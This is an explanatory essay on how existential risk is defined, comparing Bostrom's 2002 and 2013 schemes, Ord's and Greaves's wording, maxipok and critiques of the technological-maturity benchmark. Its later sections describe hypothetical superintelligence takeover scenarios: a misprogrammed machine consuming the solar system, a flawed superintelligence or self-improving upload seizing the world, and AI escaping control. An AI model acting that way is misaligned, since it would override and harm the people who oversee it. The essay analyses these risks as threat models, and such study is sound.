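# How existential risk is defined, and the futures those definitions assume

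## What a definition of existential risk has to settle

An existential risk is a chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of what it could have achieved. Common examples are an all-out nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, a large asteroid impact, and a superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than any human) that pursues badly chosen goals. Novelists and scientists worried about human extinction long before anyone used the term in this sense. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) grouped extinction with outcomes in which people survive but humanity never becomes what it might have become.

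Extinction is fairly easy to recognise, but a loss of potential is harder because nobody can point to what was lost. Judging that humanity has lost its potential requires some idea of the future it would otherwise have had, and much of the dispute over existential risk is about that future.

### A risk and a catastrophe

Writers often use "existential risk" both for a terrible event and for the chance that it happens. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes an existential catastrophe, which is a type of possible event, from an existential risk, which is a risk of such an event. Using one term for both can make a sentence hard to interpret. The research group Convergence Analysis, in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, gives an example from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that a pandemic arising from a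 certain kind of research had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this is implausible, since any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction, however small. Presumably they meant that one such pandemic in ten thousand would end in extinction.

The size of a risk depends on what people know at the time. Bostrom uses the best current subjective estimate of the probability, so he counts the first atomic test as the first existential risk that humans created. Before the test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but the people who ran the test could not yet rule it out.

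A definition of existential risk has to distinguish it from two related terms. Extinction risk covers only the chance that humanity ceases to exist. Global catastrophic risk is the chance of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. If a plague killed a tenth of the world's people and civilisation then rebuilt itself, that would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

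### Bostrom's grid

To place existential risks among other risks, Bostrom sorts risks by scope (how many people a risk threatens) and intensity (how badly it would affect each of them). Probability is a third dimension, which he leaves off the diagram.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | A genocide |
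| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

This grid depends most on the meaning of "terminal". The word covers death and also irreversible damage that leaves the victims far less able to live the kind of life they hope for. A life sentence in prison is a terminal outcome for one person, even though the prisoner may live for decades, and permanent enslavement is one for a people. Bostrom applies the same idea to humankind as a whole, so a world full of living people can fall in the same cell of the grid as one with no people left.

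Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as an "endurable" global risk because humanity could eventually recover from it. He does not mean that it would be tolerable, and he adds that it could well be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. A limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan also falls outside the existential category, although it would pose a terminal risk to the cities most likely to be hit.

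Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later revised the grid and replaced "terminal" with "crushing". Beyond "global" he added "trans-generational", for harms that reach many generations, and "pan-generational", for harms that reach all or almost all of them. He defined an existential risk as one that is at least crushing and at least pan-generational, so most of the people it affects have not been born.

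### Three wordings

The three most widely used definitions all refer to a loss of potential. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and also the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential for "desirable future development". In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted by Convergence Analysis, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens this destruction.

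The changes in wording are small, but they affect the meaning. "Premature" excludes extinction at a ripe age, when the universe can no longer support humanity. "Desirable" makes it explicit that some developments would not be an achievement, which introduces a value judgement. Ord does not mention extinction separately because he treats it as one way of destroying humanity's potential. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the other ways as a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity cannot recover. All three definitions use the word "potential", and Ord says he has chosen not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines it.

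### The ideas behind them

Some of the vocabulary comes from transhumanism, the view that it is good to use technology to explore posthuman ways of living. Posthumans, in Bostrom's usage, are beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities than ours and much longer lives, whom humans might one day become through technology. Some transhumanists also expect a technological singularity, a supposed point at which self-improving machines bring change too fast and too deep for anyone to foresee, but transhumanism does not depend on this forecast.

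Other terms concern whose well-being counts. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. A total utilitarian therefore counts it as a loss when a happy life could have begun but did not. The philosopher Jan Narveson resisted this step, saying that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". This suggests a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If everyone alive died tomorrow, holders of both views could deplore the deaths, but a total utilitarian would also count the loss of all the generations that would have followed, and so would think the event vastly worse than the deaths alone. Greaves notes that the enormous badness of early extinction follows quite naturally from the total view, but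 that it is much less clear what person-affecting theorists should conclude.

Longtermists hold that future people matter as much as present ones, and that shaping the far future should be a high priority because so many people could live in it. Strong longtermism is the further claim that effects on the far future matter most in our most important choices today.

These ideas entered the field at different times. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the field's history into three waves. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and drew on transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Its members were concerned with anything that could keep humanity from a vast and technologically advanced future. The second began after 2009, when effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, brought in money, new people and longtermism. In this wave,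 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a rival definition based on lost expected value (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability). In the third and most recent wave, researchers from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy have studied the weaknesses of global systems. They are less interested in the distant future and share no single ethical theory. Beard and Torres do not claim that any wave replaced the one before it, and many scholars have moved between them. Their account is not neutral, since it places some of Torres's own work in the latest wave.

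### Four questions and one case

Anyone applying a standard definition has to decide four things: who or what has to survive, what future to measure the loss against, how large the loss must be, and how permanent it must be. One test case is a world that stays at today's technology for a million years, with nearly eight billion people alive at any time, living about as well as people do now. It shows how much depends on those decisions, because nobody in it suffers anything we would ordinarily call a catastrophe. The case is a poor forecast, though. Bostrom argues that the longer the period, the less likely a civilisation is to stay in the narrow band between collapse and much greater power.

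The first question is what has to survive. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, by the figure Beard and Torres use, so a million years is more than three times the species' current age. In that time, its members might evolve into something a biologist would classify as a different species. If *Homo sapiens* has to survive, humanity would then have gone extinct along the way, perhaps without anyone noticing. Few writers in this literature want that result. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Ord, quoted in Convergence Analysis's *Are existential risks just about humanity*, focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he extends the word "humanity" to any new moral agents we give rise to. Greaves concludes that the best definition in terms of extinction alone is the premature extinction of intelligent,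 sentient life that began on Earth. Under that definition, the standstill is not a catastrophe while it lasts. But she argues that defining existential risk by extinction alone leaves out too much, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

The million-year standstill involves no loss compared with the present, but it counts as a catastrophe compared with what those years could have contained. In 2002 Bostrom made the comparison with a posthuman future, and he listed "technological arrest" among the crunches, one of his four classes of existential risk (the others are bangs, shrieks and whimpers). He suggested that the step to a posthuman world might simply prove too difficult. He also recognised that if failing to develop technological civilisation is itself an existential disaster, a humanity without technology has no chance of avoiding one. In 2013 he made the comparison with "technological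 maturity", his term for capabilities that give close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. By that standard, a civilisation that levels off far below technological maturity has also suffered an existential catastrophe.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion, but conditionally. In a passage that Convergence Analysis reproduces, he writes that *if* our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then anything that locks in the present state is an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child feels no immediate pain, but the long-term outcome may be catastrophic. The comparison helps readers who already accept Ord's condition. We know what an uneducated child misses because we have seen other children go to school, but nobody has seen the civilisation that people locked into the present state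 would miss.

A definition also has to settle how large the loss must be. Bostrom says it must be "drastic". Ord leaves the threshold vague but requires that the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains. Suppose the standstill lasts a million years and humanity then dies out. With 7.8 billion people alive at any time, each living a hundred years, about 78 trillion people would have lived during it. That is nearly 800 times the 100 billion who have lived so far, on the higher of two estimates that Beard and Torres give. But it is less than one per cent of the 10¹⁶ lives in Bostrom's most cautious estimate of what humanity could have, which assumes a billion people on Earth for a billion years. He also gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of human life if biological humans spread through the reachable universe. The standstill would supply less than one part in 10¹⁸ of those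 years.

The standstill falls short of the two estimates for different reasons. It falls below the Earth-bound estimate only because it does not last long enough, and a standstill of a billion years, with no new technology, would more than make up the difference. No amount of time on Earth would bring it up to the cosmic estimate. These comparisons cover the number of lives and ignore their quality, and only someone close to total utilitarianism would judge the size of the loss directly from these numbers.

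Suppose instead that progress starts again after the million years and humanity goes on to reach technological maturity. Some forty thousand generations have lived in the meantime. For Bostrom this is no longer an existential catastrophe, because the potential was never permanently lost. In 2002 he had already classed worldwide "dark ages" as endurable, provided they pass. He went further in 2013, when he discussed how soon a mature civilisation needs to start producing value. His criterion was getting onto a track that leads to near-optimal use of cosmic resources, and he called a delay of several million years before that happens "brief". Ord is a little less strict about permanence, since he allows that a catastrophe may leave some remote chance of recovery. He could therefore count a standstill as an existential catastrophe if it looked almost certain to last.

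A million-year standstill would outlast everyone now alive, and Bostrom recognised in 2002 that delay matters to them. Many people very much want not to die and would like to become posthuman themselves. If a desirable future has to include them, he wrote, then without a breakthrough in extending life or preserving the dead, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would miss it. He left open whether a desirable future does have to include them. In 2013 he argued that even a person-affecting view should lead us to consider the very long run, because individuals in a technologically mature civilisation could live for an unlimited time. But that gives people a stake in the long run only if they live to see maturity, and nobody alive at the start of the standstill would.

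## Posthumanity and technological maturity as the benchmark

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes for each of two benchmarks, posthuman civilisation and technological maturity. Most of the classes are ways of never reaching the benchmark future or of reaching it in a bad form.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The 2002 names echo T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang. In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a crunch, human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity emerges, but it covers only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but slowly and irrevocably loses all or nearly all of what we value.

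Posthumanity appears in three of these four definitions. Humanity never reaches it in a crunch, reaches a flawed form of it in a shriek, and reaches it in a whimper only for it to go wrong later. Only a bang can be defined without it. Bostrom points out that even this definition rests on a value assumption, that being alive is not worse than not existing. If Schopenhauer was right that it would be better not to exist, Bostrom says, then humanity's choosing to die out would not be a disaster.

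Bostrom explains posthumanity only in an endnote, as "a society of technologically highly enhanced beings". He does not say how much greater their capacities must be than ours, or how much longer their lives must be. He also does not require these beings to be happy, free or kind to one another, so his definition of a shriek has to add "desirable" as a separate condition. He concedes that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, though he thinks some would qualify under most reasonable interpretations of the word.

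He also suggests estimating "our chances of creating a posthuman world" by assigning a probability to each way of failing, adding these up, and subtracting the total from one. But this gives the chance of a posthuman world only if every future that avoids existential disaster is posthuman, which rules out a future where people stay as they are and do well.

### Technological maturity

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) divided possible futures differently, into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In 2013 Bostrom kept extinction, collapse and plateau, but he defined every class relative to a level of capability and no longer used the word "posthuman" in the definitions.

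In the 2013 scheme, human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, progress levels off, or collapse and recovery keep repeating. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them.

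A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and control over nature are close to the greatest achievable given enough time and no catastrophe on the way. Bostrom expects that such a civilisation could settle space with self-replicating probes, modify human biology, emulate whole brains on computers, and build artificial minds that are both sentient and superintelligent. It doesn't have to do any of these things to count as mature, as long as it could easily and quickly develop and deploy the technologies once it decided to.

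He measures against maturity because such capabilities could produce outcomes of great value, "such as astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives". Mature technology would use matter and energy more efficiently, and space settlement would bring in far more of both. He focuses on capability and long-run prospects and gives little weight to what a civilisation produces at first, because a newly mature civilisation would have only one planet and perhaps some of its surroundings. Nothing travels faster than light, so it would need billions of years to reach even one per cent of the resources it could ever obtain.

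Anyone can apply the first two classes of the new scheme without a theory of value, because whether a civilisation died out or stopped short of maturity is a descriptive question. Flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement, and Bostrom accepts that this makes existential risk a partly evaluative concept. By "dismally" he means that humanity can realise only a small part of the value it otherwise could have. One of his examples is a world in which machines that lack consciousness have replaced people; such a world might be enormously rich but would have nobody to enjoy it.

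### Four futures under both schemes

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of this whole approach, gives the example of a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. The table lists this future alongside three others.

| Future | 2002 class | 2013 class |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Bang | Human extinction |
| A fair society stays at today's technology for a billion years | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (progress levels off) |
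| One uploaded mind rules the world | Shriek | Flawed realisation |
| Values erode over a long evolution | Whimper | Flawed realisation if the decline was built in from the start, otherwise subsequent ruination |

An asteroid that kills everyone counts as "human extinction" in Bostrom's 2013 scheme only if it strikes before humanity reaches technological maturity. After maturity, the loss of everyone might count as "subsequent ruination", or it might not be an existential catastrophe at all. If humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out when the universe can no longer support it, Bostrom calls that an existential success.

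Both schemes count the fair society as an existential catastrophe regardless of how its members live. This fits awkwardly with Bostrom's account of how severe an existential risk has to be. In 2013 he required at least a "crushing" harm, meaning death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, but nobody in the fair society lives worse than people do today. His 2002 test for a terminal outcome raises the same problem because it depends on the life people aspire to, and people who already have that life would lose nothing. The fair society's loss is crushing only in comparison with a future that its members never had and may never have wanted.

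An upload is a mind copied from a brain into a computer that emulates the brain. In Bostrom's scenario, an enhanced upload works out how to make itself smarter, and the smarter version is even better at improving itself. If this happens suddenly, one mind may become superhuman while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. It could then stop others from uploading and arrange the world to suit its preferences. Under the 2013 scheme, this is a flawed realisation if the upload has near-maximal technology or could quickly develop it. If the upload froze technology well short of that level, the same tyranny would be stagnation.

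A case's category can also depend on the nature of the ruler. In another endnote, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back for ever. He classes this as a shriek unless the machine is too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, though the two cases could be exactly alike for the people held back.

Bostrom describes how values could erode in an appendix that he calls a suggestive narrative, not a proof. Uploads and machine intelligences can copy themselves almost at once, so they could evolve much faster than animals do. Some would spend part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning anything we value that isn't economically productive. Those without hobbies would have more resources to compete with. If property rights were enforced almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they had, but their share of the total would shrink. Otherwise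 they would probably die out, and the activities that replaced theirs might involve no consciousness at all. He thinks the only way to prevent this may be a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, that could tax the beings without hobbies.

Bostrom's 2002 paper classed this decline as a whimper whenever it began. In the 2013 scheme, the classification depends on whether the decline was already unavoidable when humanity reached maturity, for instance because it had split into competing factions that nobody could reunite. If so, the outcome is a flawed realisation. The distinction matters in practice because Bostrom thinks we can do nothing about what happens after maturity except make sure humanity starts from a good position.

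### What changed between 2002 and 2013

In 2002 Bostrom's benchmark was posthumanity, a kind of being. By 2013 it was technological maturity, a level of capability that various kinds of being could have. The newer scheme also classifies some cases more easily. Suppose people gradually stopped having children and the last of them died peacefully in a few centuries. The 2013 scheme counts this as human extinction, but it doesn't fit easily into any of the 2002 categories. It is hard to call it a bang, because it isn't a sudden disaster. It isn't a crunch, because no human life continues, and it isn't a shriek or a whimper, because no posthuman civilisation arises. Bostrom did consider a gradual loss of fertility in 2002, but he left it off his list of bangs because it seemed too unlikely, and did not discuss whether it was too slow.

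The 2002 and 2013 accounts differ more on people who master every technology but leave their own bodies and minds unchanged. It is unclear how to classify them under the 2002 account, because nothing has thwarted their potential to become posthuman, yet they are not the posthuman world that Bostrom treated as success. By the 2013 standard they are technologically mature, and the remaining question is how well they use their capabilities.

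Both schemes still count a permanent standstill as a failure. The link to posthumanity is looser in the 2013 scheme but remains, because Bostrom's examples of mature capabilities include modifying human biology and creating superintelligent minds. A civilisation with those capabilities could make posthumans whenever it chose.

Bostrom's 2002 paper used posthumanity as its benchmark, so Cremer and Kemp are slightly inaccurate when they call the failure to attain technological maturity the "original" definition. They also overstate his typology when they write that it treats anything short of exploring every option and exploiting all available matter as failure. A flawed realisation has to lose most of the achievable value, so a civilisation that realised a reasonably large part of its potential would not count as a failure. Cremer and Kemp are right, however, that a good life for everyone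 at today's level of technology would count as one.

### Why the benchmark is so high

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the clearest reasoning for this high standard. It begins with suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms". Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, and an advanced civilisation could have used that energy to support people living worthwhile lives, so delay means fewer such lives.

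To estimate the loss, he assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If the people were minds simulated on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

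These numbers seem to recommend developing technology as fast as possible, and Bostrom grants that they do at first sight. He then points out that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that we could realistically cause would last for years or decades. Suppose that the resources will stay usable for a billion years. One per cent of that is ten million years, so a total utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years in return for a single percentage point more chance of ever settling space. Safety beats speed by a wide margin. (Later writers often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the cost of failing to expand at all, as a reference entry titled *astronomical waste* notes, although Bostrom's title referred to the cost of delay.)

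The danger in this argument is a "failure to colonize at all", which could come about through extinction but would be just as complete if humanity stayed peacefully on Earth. If the loss is what humanity could have done with the stars, a definition that aims to capture it has to set the benchmark somewhere near the technology needed to use them.

In 2013 Bostrom gave three estimates of what the whole future could contain.

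| What the estimate counts | Main assumptions | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Human lives on Earth | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Years of biological human life in the reachable universe | One star in a thousand has a planet that supports a billion people for a billion years | 10³⁴ years |
| Years of life for emulated human minds | Each star powers 10⁴² computer operations a second for five billion years, and a brain needs 10¹⁷ | 10⁵⁴ years |

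He calls several of these inputs debatable but says that a few orders of magnitude hardly affect the conclusion. That holds for the astronomy but not for the gap between biological and emulated life. At 10⁴² operations a second, one star could run 10²⁵ minds at once, and over five billion years they would together live 5 × 10³⁴ years. A single star surrounded by computers would therefore supply more life than the biological estimate gives for the entire reachable universe. The largest figure depends heavily on whether emulated minds would have experiences and whether their lives would be worth as much as ours.

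The fair society, with eight billion people at a time, would contain about eight times as many lives as the Earth-bound estimate, but less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the years of life in the biological estimate for the reachable universe. On that scale, it is almost indistinguishable from extinction next week. Cremer and Kemp object that many people would find it unintuitive to treat such a future and an early nuclear extinction as morally equivalent. Bostrom claims only that stagnation is of "comparable seriousness" to extinction, and anyone who adds up lives across the reachable universe will find it hard to disagree.

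Bostrom's argument assumes that value adds up, so that one person's happiness counts for no less because many others are happy too, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived. He thinks it is enough if a significant part of value works this way. The argument also allows that a good life involves more than pleasure, including relationships, noble character and beauty. Someone who thinks that what matters most is that a flourishing civilisation exists, and that making it a trillion times larger adds little, has much less reason to measure losses against the number of lives that settling space could support.

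The result also changes on a person-affecting view. Extinction would then take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. Bostrom calls that a large disaster, but one comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. He adds that we should give at least a one per cent chance that some of these people will live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, perhaps through a breakthrough against ageing. This makes the stakes for them astronomical again, but it weakens the case for putting safety first, because a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone against the risk that people die of old age before space is settled.

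### Maxipok

Bostrom uses these numbers to derive a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. On the lowest estimate, 10¹⁶ lives, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point has an expected value of 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. If such tiny reductions are worth so much, someone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity can usually ignore an action's other benefits and consider only its effect on existential risk.

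Bostrom presents maxipok as a rule of thumb that leaves room for other moral aims. Its purpose is to keep scarce altruistic effort from going to projects that feel good but achieve little. He also notes unresolved problems in reasoning about very small chances and infinite values. Maxipok differs from a rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, because a change in the vacuum state that began in a distant galaxy could destroy us at any moment. If we considered only the worst case, we would have to act as if extinction were near, and Bostrom says we might as well start partying.

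An "OK" outcome requires more than people surviving and living decently. Bostrom states the aim as maximising the chance that we someday reach technological maturity in a way that is not dismally and irremediably flawed. The fair society is therefore not OK, so maxipok would give the same score to a plan that leads to it and a plan that leads to early extinction. Anyone following the rule would still prefer one plan if their other values favoured it, but the rule itself gives no reason to choose between them. Critics have also questioned whether futures divide neatly into OK and lost.

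### Closing off posthuman change

Bostrom's definitions do not require *Homo sapiens* to survive. In 2013 he added that turning into something else might be very desirable, and that permanently ruling out any such change in human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

In 2002 this had followed from the definition of a crunch, without the qualifier "may". In 2013 Bostrom needed other support for it, part of which comes from his view of posthuman lives. In a summary of his essay "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", he says that some posthuman ways of being would be extremely worthwhile and that becoming posthuman could be good for human beings. If he is right, a permanent ban would deprive people of a great deal even if it never reduced the number of lives.

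Suppose that a world government permanently bans human enhancement and mind uploading but encourages space settlement. Ordinary humans could still live the 10³⁴ years in the biological estimate. If only biological lives count and they are about as good as posthuman ones, the ban loses almost nothing. If emulated lives count equally, it loses all but one part in 10²⁰ of the total. So the astronomical number of possible future people is not enough to establish that such a ban would be an existential catastrophe. One also needs a view about how good posthuman lives would be, or about whether emulated minds matter.

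One could also defend the claim on grounds of caution, since we don't know whether posthuman lives would be better than ours and shouldn't make it impossible to find out. But the same caution applies to becoming posthuman, because if everyone did so and nobody could go back, ordinary human life would be closed off just as firmly. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that published Bostrom's 2013 paper on its website, accepts part of this. It says replacing ourselves with intelligent machines need not be an existential catastrophe, but might be one if the machines' quality of life turned out to be far lower than ours.

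### Does maturity leave the choice of values open?

*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, asks what "potential" means. One answer, from transhumanism, equates it with becoming posthuman and with ever-increasing productivity and efficiency. If the benchmark depends on that answer, people who reject transhumanism have little reason to accept the definition.

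Bostrom replies that maturity is worth having even if we are deeply unsure what is valuable. We may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes, so he thinks we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He wants humanity to gain far better judgement and coordination and far greater technological power, without its values being corrupted on the way. Better coordination and technology would give our descendants more options, and better judgement would help them understand what each one involved. People who care most about justice, people who care most about knowledge and people with no settled view could all want to let those descendants decide what to pursue.

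This is a good argument against closing off the future in general. If we suspect that our moral views are confused, as our ancestors' views often were, we have reason to avoid any arrangement that nobody can later correct. The argument applies to both a permanent tyranny and a permanent ban on enhancement, and it doesn't depend on total utilitarianism. It is much less clear that the argument justifies setting the benchmark close to the maximum possible power over nature.

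The 2013 classes depend on value judgements, even though anyone can check whether a civilisation stopped short of maturity without taking sides about what is good. Greaves explains that when we replace the evaluative part of a definition with descriptive language that we think picks out the important cases, we draw on our own evaluative and empirical beliefs. Someone with different beliefs may find that the description picks out the wrong cases, as "never reaches technological maturity" does for a person who would be content with the fair society.

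Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, although he thinks it probably would be in most cases. This keeps the classification neutral. But under maxipok, we should try to avoid existential catastrophes, and that is good advice only if they are bad. Concluding that we should work to prevent a society because it would never reach maturity therefore requires a value judgement that the classification leaves out.

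Bostrom also argues from moral uncertainty. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effects. If we are unsure whether it would be bad but sure that it would not be good, we have reason to prevent it. This is convincing for biodiversity, but staying at today's level of technology might be good. Bostrom warns that a future invention might let almost anyone cause enormous destruction, in which case stopping technological development might save us. Some people also think that a world with less power over nature would be better to live in. If a future might be good or bad, we have to weigh the two possibilities, and Bostrom says that how to take moral uncertainty into account is an open question.

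He also compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket would be stable on the launch pad or in space, but it cannot hover for long. If it hovers to save fuel, it eventually crashes, so it is better to burn more fuel now and escape. This explains why someone might not want humanity to stay in its present condition even if they like it. But the argument is about danger, and the fair society is stipulated to be a rocket that hovers for a billion years without crashing. If stagnation is bad only because it probably wouldn't last, a stagnation that did last should not count as a catastrophe. If it does count, the objection must be that the society missed what lay beyond, and the rocket comparison doesn't support that objection because it takes for granted that the rocket should reach space.

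The word "never" in Bostrom's definition raises a further difficulty. Permanent stagnation occurs if humanity never reaches maturity, but when Bostrom explains why this would be so bad, he speaks of destroying the *opportunity* to reach it. Suppose that the people of the fair society could resume technological progress at any time, but each generation discusses it and decides against it, until the ageing sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. They meet the definition of stagnation, even though nobody has destroyed any opportunity for nearly all of the billion years.

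Greaves makes a similar point about space. One might regard a successful settlement beyond Earth as an "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Cotton-Barratt's term for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. Yet one might still deny that never settling space is a catastrophe, because never doing something is not an event. An event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a coup that made further technological progress impossible could be an existential catastrophe, while a long series of free decisions not to pursue it would not be. This seems to be what should follow from an argument for keeping options open, and it is narrower than the 2013 definition.

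Bostrom also appeals to the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases our concern for the future on loyalty to a shared human project. Adams includes in it a more just, rewarding and peaceful society, the search for knowledge, artistic and cultural traditions, and the lives of our children and grandchildren. Extinction would end all of this, while the fair society would continue most of it for far longer than any human tradition has lasted. Its science might eventually lack the instruments it needs, and Adams might see some loss there, since he describes the search for knowledge as potentially endless. But his view offers no obvious reason to put that loss in the same class as everybody's death.

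Humanity could reach technological maturity and then decide to live modestly, with ordinary human bodies and no expansion into space. It would have every option that Bostrom wanted it to have, and may also have the wisdom to choose among them. If value adds up across lives, as *Astronomical Waste* assumes, this civilisation would be using almost none of what it could, and if it never changed its mind, its future would be a flawed realisation. On another theory of value, it may have chosen well. Bostrom can say that such a civilisation would be better placed than we are to judge which theory is right, but then he cannot count its decision as a catastrophe in advance without answering the question he meant to leave to it.

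## Superintelligence, the singularity and slower routes to the same loss

Neither posthumanity nor technological maturity has to arrive quickly. A civilisation that reached maturity after a hundred thousand years would meet Bostrom's standard as well as one that took a decade. Yet some of the best-known scenarios feature a machine that becomes far more intelligent than people within a short time. If such a leap were impossible, some of the scenarios could not happen, but the definitions might still hold.

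### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He meant one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control.

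The argument that humans would fall far behind depends on the improvements not shrinking too fast. If each machine gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain, however many generations followed.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument and named the event the singularity. He wrote that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because we can try out possibilities in our heads. He argued that minds that did this much faster than we do would make a similar break with our own past, after which our models of the future would no longer apply. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

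Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage in business, war and even art that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first. He listed human extinction as one possible result and suggested that it might not be the most frightening. Minds about as capable as ours might instead survive as components of larger systems, perhaps so devoted to a single task that we would consider them insane.

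Writers in 2026 still disagree about whether AI systems could keep improving themselves in this way. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems reach a singularity through repeated self-improvement. The model assumes that only limited resources disturb the process. Jedlička thinks such unhindered progress is highly unlikely, because technology develops within a society that can resist or redirect it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does not assume that anyone will build AI with general human-level intelligence or that future systems will escape control, and it treats arguments that involve either possibility as conditional. None of this shows that self-sustaining improvement is technically impossible. Jedlička's objection is about what people would allow, and Vinge's point about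 competition counts against it.

### What the definitions need and what the scenarios need

In Bostrom's 2002 paper, the word "singularity" appears only in the reference list, in the titles of Vinge's essay, a critical discussion of Vinge's idea, and a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. Bostrom took the names of his four classes partly from Earman's title, which refers to singularities in spacetime. He cites both Vinge and the critical discussion when he introduces superintelligence, so he knew the idea and chose not to build his definition on it.

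An asteroid can satisfy that definition as well as a machine can. Whether his posthuman benchmark requires a singularity depends on how broadly one uses the word. Vinge counted any creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a singularity, including through biology or close links between people and computers. In that sense, a posthuman civilisation has been through a singularity almost by definition, because posthumans have much greater intellectual capacities than we do. In the narrower sense of runaway change that nobody can foresee, a posthuman civilisation need not have been through one, since people could enhance themselves slowly over many generations.

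Vinge also described a world in which the singularity never came. Computer hardware would stop improving, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably see the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. If people never became posthuman by another route either, this golden age would count as a crunch under Bostrom's 2002 scheme. The lack of a singularity could therefore be part of an existential catastrophe, and a singularity would not be one if it went well.

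Some of the scenarios on Bostrom's list depend on superintelligence. One of the bangs is a badly programmed superintelligence whose makers mistake a subgoal for its ultimate goal. It is told to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. One of the shrieks is a flawed superintelligence, which results from the same kind of mistake but takes over the world and carries out its faulty goals. A third scenario is an upload that keeps making itself smarter, in a loop much like Good's.

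Only one of the ten named bangs involves a superintelligence, and none of the four named crunches requires one. Of the three named shrieks, two are takeovers by a superhuman mind. The third is a repressive world government, which Bostrom says a small group could set up if it controlled the first superintelligence. Without superintelligence, most of the named shrieks would drop out, while nuclear war, engineered disease and resource depletion would remain. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he did not divide that figure among the scenarios, so how much of it depends on superintelligence is unknown.

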